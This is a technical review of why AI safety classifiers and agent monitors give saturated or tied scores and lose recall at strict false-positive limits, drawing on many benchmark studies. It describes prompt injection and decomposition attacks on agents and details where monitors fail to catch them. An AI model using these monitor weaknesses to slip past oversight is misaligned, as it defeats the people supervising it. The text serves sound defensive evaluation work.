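Training thus multiplies the reference odds by exp(reward gap/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the corresponding formula for any number of possible outputs.

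In the example, the reward gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the reference model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.6, the odds are 1.5. With β = 0.1, training multiplies them by e⁴, or 54.6, which gives odds of 81.9 and a probability of 0.988. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. On that reading, training gives the reward far too much weight as evidence, since multiplying the odds by 1.56 would have moved the probability from 0.6 to the true 0.7.

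The table shows the best probability for other values, always starting from a reference probability of 0.6.

| True probability | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.99997 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.988 | 1 after rounding | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.99992 | 1 after rounding | 1 |

With any penalty, the exact probabilities stay in the right order, and ties come only from rounding. Reducing the penalty's weight, β, can improve the ranking. The logit after training is the reference logit plus (2p − 1)/β, where p is the true probability, so a small β gives more weight to p and less to the reference model's mistakes. Without a penalty, a case with a true probability of 0.55 ends up tied with one at 0.95, though training that stops before this optimum can still leave their scores in order. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*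 that some recent work recommends dropping the penalty for models that reason at length.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the expected-reward objective. The penalty counteracts this pressure rather than causing it.

Theorists disagree about how far this pressure goes when many outputs are correct. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, without a term that rewards variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single output. Dymetman shows instead that a model earns the full reward however it divides its probability among the correct outputs. Dymetman is right about the objective, but the two accounts agree when the choice is between "safe" and "unsafe", because one verdict has a higher expected reward than the other.

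Ma and colleagues also measured the effect while training an 8-billion-parameter language model on maths problems with a 0/1 reward. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They calculated confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, which differs from the probability of a safety verdict. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't establish that guard models trained this way behave the same way.

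### One reasoning text in place of many

A model that reasons in writing before giving its verdict could write many different texts about the same case. Its overall probability that the case is unsafe is an average over those texts, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. In a single run, the model writes only one text, and the tool reads the probability of "unsafe" that follows it. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of writing a text that leads to a probability of 0.99 and a 30% chance of writing one that leads to 0.01. The average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, but each run gives a score of either 0.99 or 0.01.

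Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, explain the effect as a loss of the model's initial uncertainty once it commits to one reasoning text. Written reasoning narrowed the spread of probability over the possible judgments in all 12 comparisons they report. With only two verdicts, a narrow spread means a probability near 0 or 1. On a scale of 1 to 9, it can also mean near-certainty about a 5, so written reasoning does not always push a score to an end of its scale.

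This mechanism can put cases in the wrong order, unlike a uniform increase in logits. Suppose every harmful case has the mix of texts just described, while every harmless one has the reverse, with 30% of texts ending at 0.99 and 70% at 0.01. The average score is then 0.696 for each harmful case and 0.304 for each harmless one, so averages separate the two classes perfectly. With one run per case, a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one 49% of the time, scores lower 9% of the time and ties 42% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.70. The saturation floor is 30%, so no threshold catches any harmful cases within a 1% FPR limit.

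More runs bring the score closer to the average. With five independent runs per case, a tool that requires all five to end at 0.99 has an FPR of 0.24% and a recall of 17%. With 20 runs, requiring at least 12 to end at 0.99 gives an FPR of 0.5% and a recall of 89%. Making the model write its most likely text every time is no substitute for multiple runs, because the score becomes repeatable but still depends on one text.

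Reinforcement learning could make extra runs less useful. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), two outputs with the same reward keep their relative probabilities at the exact optimum. In theory, a model that argued a case in several ways before training would still do so afterwards. But Dymetman argues that real models often cannot represent this optimum, and that a small β then pushes them towards a few outputs. In a toy model with nine correct sequences, a β of 0.1 put 97% of the probability on one of them. An oversight model that collapsed this way would write much the same reasoning on every run, so 20 runs would give little more information than one.

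Extreme scores after reasoning can also be justified. If a model works out that a harmless-looking piece of code sends passwords to a stranger, every run should end near 0.99. A tool that always gives 0.99 to 70% of cases and 0.01 to the rest produces the same histogram as a tool that gives every case 0.99 in 70% of runs and 0.01 in the others. Running the same cases several times distinguishes the two. Perfect agreement between runs rules out noise, but the scores may still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

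### Stated scores and round numbers

When a model writes out its score as a whole number from 1 to 10, many cases must tie. Out of 10,000 harmless cases, at least 1,000 must get the same score. This may do no harm if most of them get a 1, but the operator has at most ten thresholds that flag anything. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as judges, describes two responses of different quality that both get 4 out of 5. It proves that a single reported score can hide differences in the model's underlying probabilities. For example, a monitor might give two cases a 60% chance of an 8, with the other 40% on a 9 for case A and on a 3 for case B. The most likely score is 8 for both, although the averages are 8.4 and 6.

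A longer scale does not always reduce ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi had models score two responses to the same prompt without written reasoning, and took the most likely score for each response. On a scale of 1 to 9, GPT-4o's scores tied in 17% of pairs and those of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in 35%. On a scale of 1 to 99, the figures were 20% and 24%. The extra values did not reduce GPT-4o's ties, which suggests that the ties come from the model overusing certain numbers as well as from the limited scale.

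In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied models that state how confident they are in their own answers to maths and coding problems. The stated values clustered on a handful of numbers, and the same numbers appeared for correct and incorrect answers. To calculate the effective number of values, they square the share of reports at each value, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. If half the reports are 0.9, 30% are 0.95 and 20% are 0.8, this gives 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6 values. The models they tested had fewer than ten effective values, including one that had not yet had any of the training under study.

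They also measure a "tie tax", the AUROC lost to exact ties. Each tied pair counts as half a win, so the loss is at most half the share of pairs that tie. For example, if 40% of harmful-harmless pairs have equal scores, breaking the ties perfectly would add 0.20 to AUROC.

A reward for correct answers does not fix this, because it does not depend on the model's stated confidence. Rewarding accurate confidence need not help either. When a model sometimes writes 0.6 and sometimes 0.8 for the same case, its expected squared error is the squared error of its average report plus the variance of its reports. Training can reduce this error by making the model write the same number every time, which removes the variance. As Fan and colleagues point out, the model could still write different numbers for different cases, so the theory alone does not predict ties between cases. In their experiments,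 two methods that reward accurate stated confidence still left fewer than ten effective values.

Random variation in stated scores can also put cases in the wrong order. If a harmful case gets 7 or 9 with equal probability and a harmless one always gets 8, the harmful case scores below the harmless one half the time, although both average 8.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

A single tool can combine several of these mechanisms. For example, an agent monitor might be trained with 0/1 rewards, write out its reasoning and then state a score from 1 to 10. If its scores pile up at 10, any of these steps could be the cause, but a few checks help narrow it down. Stored logits show which ties come only from rounding. Repeated runs show how much a score depends on the text the model happened to write. Counting the distinct values shows whether the scores cluster on round numbers.

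None of these checks measures how much recall the operator loses. Suppose two tools each score 200 of 10,000 harmless cases and 80 of 100 harmful ones above 0.99, with no ties. If one tool ranks those 80 harmful cases above the 200 harmless ones and the other ranks them below, recall at 1% FPR is at least 80% for the first and zero for the second. Both tools can have the same histogram, and growing logits could have crowded the scores of either. Operators can't predict from theory which order a real tool will produce, so they have to measure recall on labelled cases.

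## Surveys of released safety classifiers

Surveys of released safety classifiers rarely measure recall at a strict threshold. They usually report accuracy and F1 at each tool's default threshold, or compare the tool's confidence with its accuracy. The results are good evidence that many classifiers are overconfident, but they provide little evidence on whether an operator could find a usable threshold.

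### Expected calibration error in early guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include the first three versions of Llama Guard, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. They scaled the probabilities of the two verdict words to sum to 1 and took the larger as the model's confidence in its verdict.

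Expected calibration error (ECE) compares this confidence with accuracy. The team sorted verdicts by confidence into 15 bins of equal width and calculated

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b, n is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Suppose 800 of 1,000 verdicts fall in a bin with a mean confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 85%. The other 200 fall in a bin with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65%. ECE is then 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.106, or 10.6%.

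On prompts, average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A single model's ECE could also vary widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

On one prompt dataset, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%. Liu and colleagues conclude that guard models tend to be overconfident, although their appendix lists MD-Judge and two versions of Aegis Guard as exceptions among the nine models. Confidence above 90% is a sign of polarization, but it doesn't show whether any scores were tied.

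Calibration was much worse on a set of jailbreak prompts than on plain HarmBench requests. WildGuard's ECE rose from 6.3% to 34.9%, and Llama Guard 3's rose from 8.8% to 46.2%. But WildGuard's F1 on the jailbreaks was 92.8%, so at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, so if the F1 and ECE figures are both right, most of the 34.9% came from correct verdicts with too little confidence. A high ECE therefore isn't always a sign of overconfidence.

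### Temperature scaling and contextual calibration

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the probabilities without retraining the models. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per model on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which many harmless requests look dangerous, and applied that temperature to every dataset. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine models, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and rose for MD-Judge from 11.4% to 14.5%. On prompts, average ECE fell by no more than 2.2 points for any model.

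Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The team gave each guard model a single space instead of a real text and recorded its probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". They then divided the probabilities for each real text by these values. With two labels, this multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by the same number for every text, which keeps the texts in the same order and is equivalent to moving the default threshold. WildGuard gave the single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplied its odds of "unsafe" by about 200. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores is therefore the same as about 0.005 on the original ones.

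Contextual calibration raised WildGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%. ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but a classifier that flagged everything with complete confidence would score zero on those datasets. Contextual calibration lowered average ECE on prompts by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points for the other five models tested. On responses, it worsened calibration for seven of the nine models.

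### Error direction, calibration and error ranking

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 1,400 cases, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. Hu examined whether each model's errors were mainly false alarms or missed harm, how well calibrated the model was, and whether its low-confidence verdicts were the most likely to be wrong.

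The last property matters when an operator sends uncertain cases to human reviewers and leaves the rest to the model. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate on the cases left to the model, averaged over every possible share of cases sent to reviewers, so a lower value is better.

| Model | FPR | Recall | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General-purpose models* | | | | |
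| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 91.3% | 12.6% | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 92.5% | 16.8% | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 73.9% | 19.5% | 0.096 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 89.8% | 19.7% | 0.137 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 45.9% | 12.7% | 0.246 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 92.3% | 36.8% | 0.300 |
| *Guard models* | | | | |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 89.1% | 9.2% | 0.069 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 83.3% | 7.6% | 0.083 |
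| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 65.5% | 15.5% | 0.094 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 49.8% | 17.8% | 0.174 |

The guard models' figures exclude one benchmark, on everyday moral judgments, because the models weren't designed for that task. WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names.

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless cases, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Some of these errors came from the answer format, in which (A) meant "flag" and (B) meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%, while its recall fell only from 100% to 97%. On the moral judgments, the swap raised OLMo's false positive rate from 3% to 73% and its recall from 20% to 98%. Some of the errors are therefore probably due to a badly placed default threshold. Hu concludes that the choice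 of model sets the balance between false alarms and misses, but an operator who has the probabilities can also change that balance by moving the threshold.

According to Hu, the three properties often disagree, but in the table this depends on which metrics are compared. ECE and AURC order only three of the 15 pairs of general-purpose models differently, and all three pairs include OLMo, which has the second-lowest ECE and the second-highest AURC. Among the guard models, ECE and AURC disagree on one pair out of six, while ECE and FPR rank the four models in opposite orders.

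Hu also fitted one temperature for each general-purpose model on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no verdicts. Mistral's ECE dropped from 19.8% to 3.5%, but the model still flagged 40.3% of harmless cases. These gains are much larger than those Liu and colleagues found, probably because Hu fitted and tested each temperature on the same mixture of data.

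Temperature scaling did not affect which cases went to reviewers either, because it doesn't change their ranking by confidence. When the least confident half went to reviewers, the error rate on the rest was 8.4% for Gemma, down from 17.3% on all cases. OLMo's error rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

A low AURC does not guarantee good recall at a low FPR. Confidence is highest at both ends of the scale, so a review of the least confident cases covers those with scores near 0.5. A harmless case with a score of 0.999 never reaches a reviewer, although such cases make a strict threshold fail.

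The general-purpose models also stated their confidence on a scale of 1 to 10. For all six models, these stated scores had a lower ECE than the token-probability scores but were worse at ranking likely errors, so choosing between the two by ECE alone would have selected the worse ranking every time.

### Newer guard models at their default thresholds

*Safety Reconstructed* covers more recent guard models and reports an average ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard 8B, 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard. Again, better calibration did not reliably mean better ranking. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked unsafe cases best, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1%. Llama Guard 3 was better calibrated, with an ECE of 9.5%, but its average area was 87.3%.

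Llama Guard 4 had an average log loss of 1.69, compared with 0.40 for ShieldGemma 9B, although their Brier scores were close (0.127 and 0.119). Llama Guard 4 probably made some of its errors with scores extremely close to 0 or 1, which would explain why only the log losses differed much. Wrong verdicts at 0.99 and 0.999999 get almost the same Brier penalty, but their log losses are 4.6 and 13.8.

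*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 open models on 79,331 texts. It reports recall, precision, F1 and accuracy for each model's default verdict, but not recall at a fixed FPR. Its "ROC-AUC" is the mean of recall and the share of harmless texts that the model passes, so it describes one operating point, not a whole curve. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which compares 19 safety classifiers, also relies on final verdicts.

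FPRs calculated from the published precision and recall range from 7% for GPT-OSS Safeguard to 54% for PoliteGuard, a politeness classifier. Qwen3Guard 4B had the highest recall, 84.0%, but its FPR was 46%. Harsh and colleagues counted its middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting that label as safe lowers recall to 46.8% and the FPR to 7%. GPT-OSS Safeguard caught 24.9% of harmful texts at about the same FPR, so Qwen3Guard's lead in recall is 22 percentage points at a matched FPR, instead of 59.

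Borderline texts in the harmless group could explain many of these false alarms without saturation. All the harmless texts came from one dataset, and the team counted a text as harmless if its automated toxicity score was no higher than 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.3, which leaves only the clearer cases in the harmless group, Qwen3Guard's false positive rate falls from 46% to about 25%.

Doubtful labels distort measured recall even more at a strict threshold. If 2% of the cases labeled harmless in a test are really harmful, a perfect tool will score them as high as the cases labeled harmful. A threshold that keeps the measured false positive rate at 1% will then flag only about half of each group, so measured recall will be about 50%.

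The default threshold can also be a poor choice for a particular language or dataset. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers Southeast Asian languages and cultures, F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1. F1 for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, hardly changed with the threshold. Polarized scores would produce this stability, because few scores would lie in the middle of the scale and moving the threshold there would change few verdicts.

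### From calibration error to recall at a fixed FPR

A tool can have a very low ECE and still have no usable threshold. The two-valued tool described earlier is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero, but no threshold that flags anything meets a 1% FPR limit.

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) does set a common limit on false positives, though at 5%. It compares Iris, a new classifier from the AI company Reflection, with seven open models. On user requests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same F1 as Iris, 88.5% against 88.8%. With each threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless requests, DeepSeek's recall was 46.6% and Iris's was 78.6%. An F1 of 88.5% requires a recall of at least 79%, so the stricter threshold lowered DeepSeek's recall by more than 30 points.

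Ovalle and colleagues attribute such losses to the clustering of reasoning models' verdict probabilities near 0 or 1. Clustering alone would not have lowered recall, so DeepSeek's scores must also have been tied or in the wrong order near the top. Reflection built the benchmark and trained Iris on the same safety policy, which may explain part of Iris's lead.

Better calibration also does not keep the FPR at its target when the data change. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested models that read both images and text. Thresholds set for a 5% FPR on training data gave about 6% on test data from the same benchmark, but 16% to 17% on a different benchmark. With calibrated scores, the FPR on the second benchmark was 17.4% for one method and 19.5% for another. The same scoring methods stayed close to the target on the first benchmark,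 so the shift in data is a more likely cause of the increase than saturation.

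## Benchmarks of monitors that watch AI agents

Two benchmarks from late 2026 set a limit on false positives, so they can show whether a monitor has a usable threshold, which tests at default thresholds cannot. For the University of Oxford benchmark, Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent working with a user and tools. The Reflection benchmark compares an activation probe with language models that state whole-number scores.

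### The Oxford misuse benchmark

The Oxford transcripts contain two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants an instruction in an email, web page or other tool result, and the agent obeys it. The harmless injection transcripts also contain planted instructions, but the agent ignores them.

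The team started from attacks in two published datasets and had Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, continue the conversations. Gemma also made up the tool results, so no tools ran. It was the main monitor as well, although the team repeated the central tests with other models.

Fourteen of the configurations used language models with different prompts, and three used guard models. Each prompted monitor scored a transcript message by message. The team converted all scores to a scale of 1 to 10, usually averaged five answers per message, and used the highest message score as the transcript's score. They measured recall at the lowest threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

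The table shows seven of the monitors with Gemma. Where no threshold met the limit, it gives the lowest FPR any threshold could reach.

| Monitor | What it read and rated | AUROC, decomposition | Recall, decomposition | AUROC, injection | Recall, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Whole conversation; overall purpose of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | None (63%) |
| Action | Whole conversation; agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
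| Single-message | Agent's latest message; action in it | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Quote | Quotes picked from the conversation; agent's behaviour | 0.953 | 93.2% | 0.990 | 99.5% |
| Input | User messages and tool results; chance of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94.4% | 0.511 | None (86%) |
| Input with examples | Same, with eight worked examples in the prompt | 0.907 | None (15%) | 0.503 | None (98%) |
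| Input plus action | Whole conversation; chance that the latest action is malicious | 0.911 | 93.7% | 0.852 | 73.2% |

### Prompt injection: ties and poor ranking together

On prompt injection, nine of the 14 prompted monitors had no usable threshold with Gemma. The intention monitor gave the top score to 63% of harmless transcripts, and the input monitor gave it to 86%. Both also had AUROCs close to 0.5. Values that low normally mean that a monitor ranks cases no better than chance, but they can also result from many tied scores alone, because AUROC counts each tie as half.

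Ties were only part of the intention monitor's problem. If every harmful transcript had received the top score, each would have tied with 63% of the harmless ones and outscored the other 37%, for an AUROC of 0.37 + 0.63/2 = 0.685. The actual AUROC was 0.521, so at least 24% of harmful transcripts must have scored below the top, and therefore below most harmless ones. Flagging top-scoring transcripts at random until the FPR reached 10% would have caught only 8% to 12% of the harmful ones, about the same share as flagging 10% of all transcripts at random.

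For the input monitor, the same calculation gives 0.57, so ties could account for most of its low AUROC of 0.511. But with Qwen3.6 27B in place of Gemma, the same prompt had a usable threshold, and its recall was still only 25.4%. The team also ran the intention monitor's prompt on nine models in total, and three had a usable threshold, with recall between 15% and 26%. Breaking the ties would therefore probably have helped these monitors very little.

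The ranking is poor because harmful and harmless transcripts both contain a planted instruction, so a monitor that rates the content of the conversation has much the same evidence in both cases. The transcripts differ in whether the agent obeys the instruction.

The action monitor read the same conversation as the intention monitor but rated only what the agent had just done. This raised AUROC from 0.521 to 0.985 and recall to 99.7% with Gemma, and raised AUROC from 0.685 to 0.992 with Qwen3.6. A similar change to the input monitor raised AUROC from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6. In the Gemma tests, the new question both improved the ranking and brought the saturation floor within the limit, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

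The guard models performed poorly on prompt injection, even though their scores did not saturate. Their scores came from the probability of the verdict word, and all three configurations had usable thresholds. Llama Guard 4 had an AUROC of only 0.803 and a recall of 49.1%, and Qwen3Guard had 0.634 and 24.2%. The guard models accept only alternating user and assistant turns, so the team merged some messages. Keeping the messages separate changed AUROC by less than 0.02, so merging does not explain the poor results. Pramod and colleagues point out that none of the guard models' harm categories covers an agent that follows an instruction its user never gave.

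### Decomposition attacks: ties despite good ranking

The decomposition results are much better evidence that saturation can itself make a monitor unusable. With Gemma, the input monitor with examples had an AUROC of 0.907, slightly higher than the single-message monitor's 0.904. But it gave 15% of harmless transcripts the top score and had no usable threshold, while the single-message monitor caught 78.4% of attacks. Randomly flagging enough of the tied transcripts to reach a 10% FPR would still have caught fewer attacks, because it would have flagged only about two-thirds of the harmful transcripts even if all of them had received the top score.

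The contrast was sharper with Qwen3.6, where three monitors had AUROCs of 0.922 or 0.923. One had no usable threshold, one caught 80.7% of attacks and one caught 93.6%. An evaluator who compared only AUROCs would have considered them equally good.

All four monitors that failed on decomposition with Gemma had eight worked examples in their prompts, and the ten without such examples all had usable thresholds. The examples may have pushed scores to the top of the scale, although two of those four prompts worked with Qwen3.6. Averaging five answers did not prevent the tied scores.

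The earlier monitor with a saturation floor of about 25% also failed on decomposition attacks. One of its two roles summarised the untrusted text, and the other gave the verdict. The team attributes most of the saturation to the summary, which biased the verdict towards suspicion. The quote monitor, which met the limit on both kinds of attack, also divides the work, but its verdict step receives the user's task and passages copied word for word. The two designs differ in other ways too, so this comparison suggests but doesn't prove that summaries are risky.

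### Thresholds that only just meet the limit

A tie just below the top score can also reduce recall. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on a quarter of the transcripts, gave one whole-number score per message. On decomposition attacks, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts and a threshold of 10 flagged none. Only the threshold of 10 met the false-positive limit, and its recall was 54.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna also gave single whole-number scores, and its AUROC was only about 0.02 higher, but its intention and action monitors caught more than 96% of attacks. Coarse scores are a problem only when many harmless transcripts share a score near the limit.

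The single-message monitor's 78.4% recall also depended on a narrow margin. When the team resampled the test transcripts, the monitor had no usable threshold in 12% of the samples. A 10% limit is very loose for a real system. At a 2% limit, the intention, action and single-message monitors with Gemma had no usable threshold in five of the six combinations of monitor and attack.

These recall figures use thresholds chosen on the test transcripts. In a separate check on decomposition attacks, the team set thresholds on 58 other harmless transcripts, aiming for a 10% FPR. The action monitor with Gemma then flagged 13.0% of harmless test transcripts. The quote monitor with Qwen3.6 flagged 1.3%, and its recall fell from 85.9% to 54.2%. With 58 transcripts, only about six of them determine the threshold, so chance probably explains much of this variation. Across 500 random splits, the average FPR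 was close to 11%, which Pramod and colleagues attribute to thresholds landing on tied scores.

Software faults can also produce tied scores. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 wrote a long preamble and reached its output limit before giving a score, so the team's software recorded the lowest score. This fault reduced the number of distinct scores from 303 to 10 and the input monitor's AUROC on decomposition attacks from 0.967 to 0.500. The team recommends reporting the number of distinct scores alongside AUROC, since counting them doesn't require labels.

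### Early flags and refusals

A flag anywhere in a harmful transcript counts towards recall, even if the agent has not yet done anything wrong. The team therefore also measured how often the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. At its best threshold for this measure, the intention monitor's first flag fell in that window in only 16.6% of decomposition attacks, although its recall was 95.6%. Most of its other first flags came before the harmful commitment. The quote monitor did best on this measure, at 49.5%.

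Early flags aren't necessarily mistakes. The team examined 21 early flags from three monitors and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message the agent had not yet sent. Two others came at steps that were already harmful, and one was a clear false alarm.

The team also tested refusals by copying harmful transcripts up to the first harmful step and having the agent refuse to take it. Monitors that rated actions, with thresholds set for a 10% false positive rate on ordinary harmless transcripts, flagged between 28% and 48% of these refusals on most models. They still ranked completed attacks above refusals fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.91. The thresholds failed because the refusals began with suspicious requests that ordinary harmless transcripts lacked. Such a shift in the data can push the false positive rate above the limit even when no scores are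 tied.

### Taking the highest score over many steps

Scoring a run by its highest message score raises the saturation floor for long runs, because they have more chances to reach the top score. A run's score can't fall as messages are added, so a single message wrongly given the top score ties a harmless run with the worst attacks. Harmful runs' scores rise too, but many of these runs already contain a message with the top score.

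The harmless decomposition transcripts in the Oxford benchmark average about 28 messages. If each message independently had a 1% chance of receiving the top score, 25% of runs that long would contain at least one top score. Keeping that share below 10% would require a per-message chance below 0.38%, and keeping it below 1% would require a chance below 0.04%.

Scores within a run are usually correlated. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation may react to the same odd email at every message, so its mistakes cluster in a few runs. Fewer runs then reach the top score than if the scores were independent, but if every message has a 1% chance of the top score, the share of runs that reach it can't fall below 1%.

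Operators can combine the message scores in other ways. In the example with q = 1%, using the second-highest score would lower the floor from 25% to 3%, because 3% of runs have two or more messages at the top score. Using the mean of the three highest scores would lower it to 0.3%, the share of runs with three or more such messages. The improvement would be smaller if the monitor's mistakes clustered in the same runs.

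*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares such rules for combining step scores on 13 datasets of model runs, covering arithmetic problems and agent tasks. The maximum was best or tied for best on only three datasets. The mean of the three highest step scores did significantly better than the maximum on three. Averaging helped on arithmetic, where a wrong answer slightly disturbed several steps, while the maximum still worked well on agent tasks in which one step dominated. The step scores are distances with no fixed upper limit, so these results are more about how well each rule ranks runs than about how it handles ties.

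*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) uses the 95th percentile of the step scores as a compromise between the mean, which can dilute a brief but serious anomaly, and the maximum, which is sensitive to a single misjudged step. In a run of 28 messages, the 95th percentile falls between the second- and third-highest scores.

These rules suit reviews of finished runs better than live blocking. In the Oxford injection attacks, the agent typically announced the harmful action in one message and carried it out in the next. An operator who waited for a second or third high score would often be too late to stop the action.

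### Reflection's probe and whole-number scores

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested Reflection's Iris Cyber Probe on transcripts of agents doing cybersecurity work. The probe is a small network that reads the activations of Reflection's Beam model at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. Its score is a logit, so it can take a very large number of values.

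The team compared it with three general-purpose language models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model read one passage at a time, along with the conversation before it, and output a whole-number score from 0 to 100. Every monitor flagged a transcript if it flagged any passage in it. The team set separate thresholds for user requests and model assistance, then raised or lowered them together to meet the FPR target for whole transcripts.

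The team set the thresholds on 3,846 harmless validation transcripts, where a 1% limit on false positives allows 38 flags. The probe flagged 38 and Kimi K3 flagged 23. Lowering Kimi K3's thresholds by one more step would have exceeded the limit, so that step must have added at least 16 flags. Ties therefore left 15 of the permitted false positives unused. The team then measured recall and the false positive rate on 2,828 harmful and 3,454 harmless test transcripts.

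| Monitor | Recall, 1% target | Test FPR, 1% target | Recall, 5% target | Test FPR, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 80.2% | 0.98% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| Probe without memory | 75.7% | 0.98% | 92.7% | 5.27% |
| Attention probe | 71.0% | 1.04% | 93.0% | 6.02% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.3% | 1.33% | 90.7% | 5.27% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.9% | 1.22% | 92.6% | 5.85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40.1% | 0.46% | 85.8% | 4.75% |

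At the 1% target, the probe caught 15 percentage points more of the harmful transcripts than Kimi. The unused allowance cannot explain the whole gap, because Kimi was no longer operating at a stricter point than the probe on new data. On the test transcripts, Kimi's FPR was 1.22% and the probe's was 0.98%, a difference within sampling error.

The probe also ranked transcripts better. Its partial AUROC over FPRs from 0% to 10% corresponds to an average recall of 90.5%, compared with 82.9% for Kimi. This calculation connects operating points with straight lines, which credits Kimi with the recall that random flagging would add between its thresholds. The two differed by only 1.5 points at the 5% target, so Kimi's disadvantage was mostly at very low FPRs.

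Training is another likely reason. The probe learned from more than a million passages labelled by the same procedure as the test set, while the language models had only a prompt containing the policy. Finely graded scores alone were not enough for a probe to outperform a language model. The attention probe caught 71.0% of harmful transcripts, while GLM, which gave whole-number scores, caught 73.3% at a slightly higher FPR.

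DeepSeek's recall was especially low, at 40.1%, partly because its threshold was too strict. Its test FPR was only 0.46%, less than half the target. Ties could have made the threshold too strict, as they did for Kimi, but so could a difference between the validation and test transcripts.

The gap between the probe and Kimi was wider for individual passages. At the 1% transcript target, the probe flagged 65.0% of harmful passages and Kimi flagged 27.7%. The probe also flagged more harmless passages (1.59%, compared with 0.85% for Kimi), so Kimi was at a stricter operating point in this comparison.

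Alfano and colleagues also tested every monitor on isolated requests, using 1,000 harmful requests about attack techniques and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. All three language models did better than the probe at low FPRs, as measured by partial AUROC. With the thresholds from the 1% target, Kimi caught 57.6% of harmful requests at an FPR of 0.13%, while the probe caught 67.6% at an FPR of 2.00%. The probe's advantage on long agent transcripts therefore doesn't establish that probes generally rank inputs better than whole-number scores do.

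### Trusted monitors

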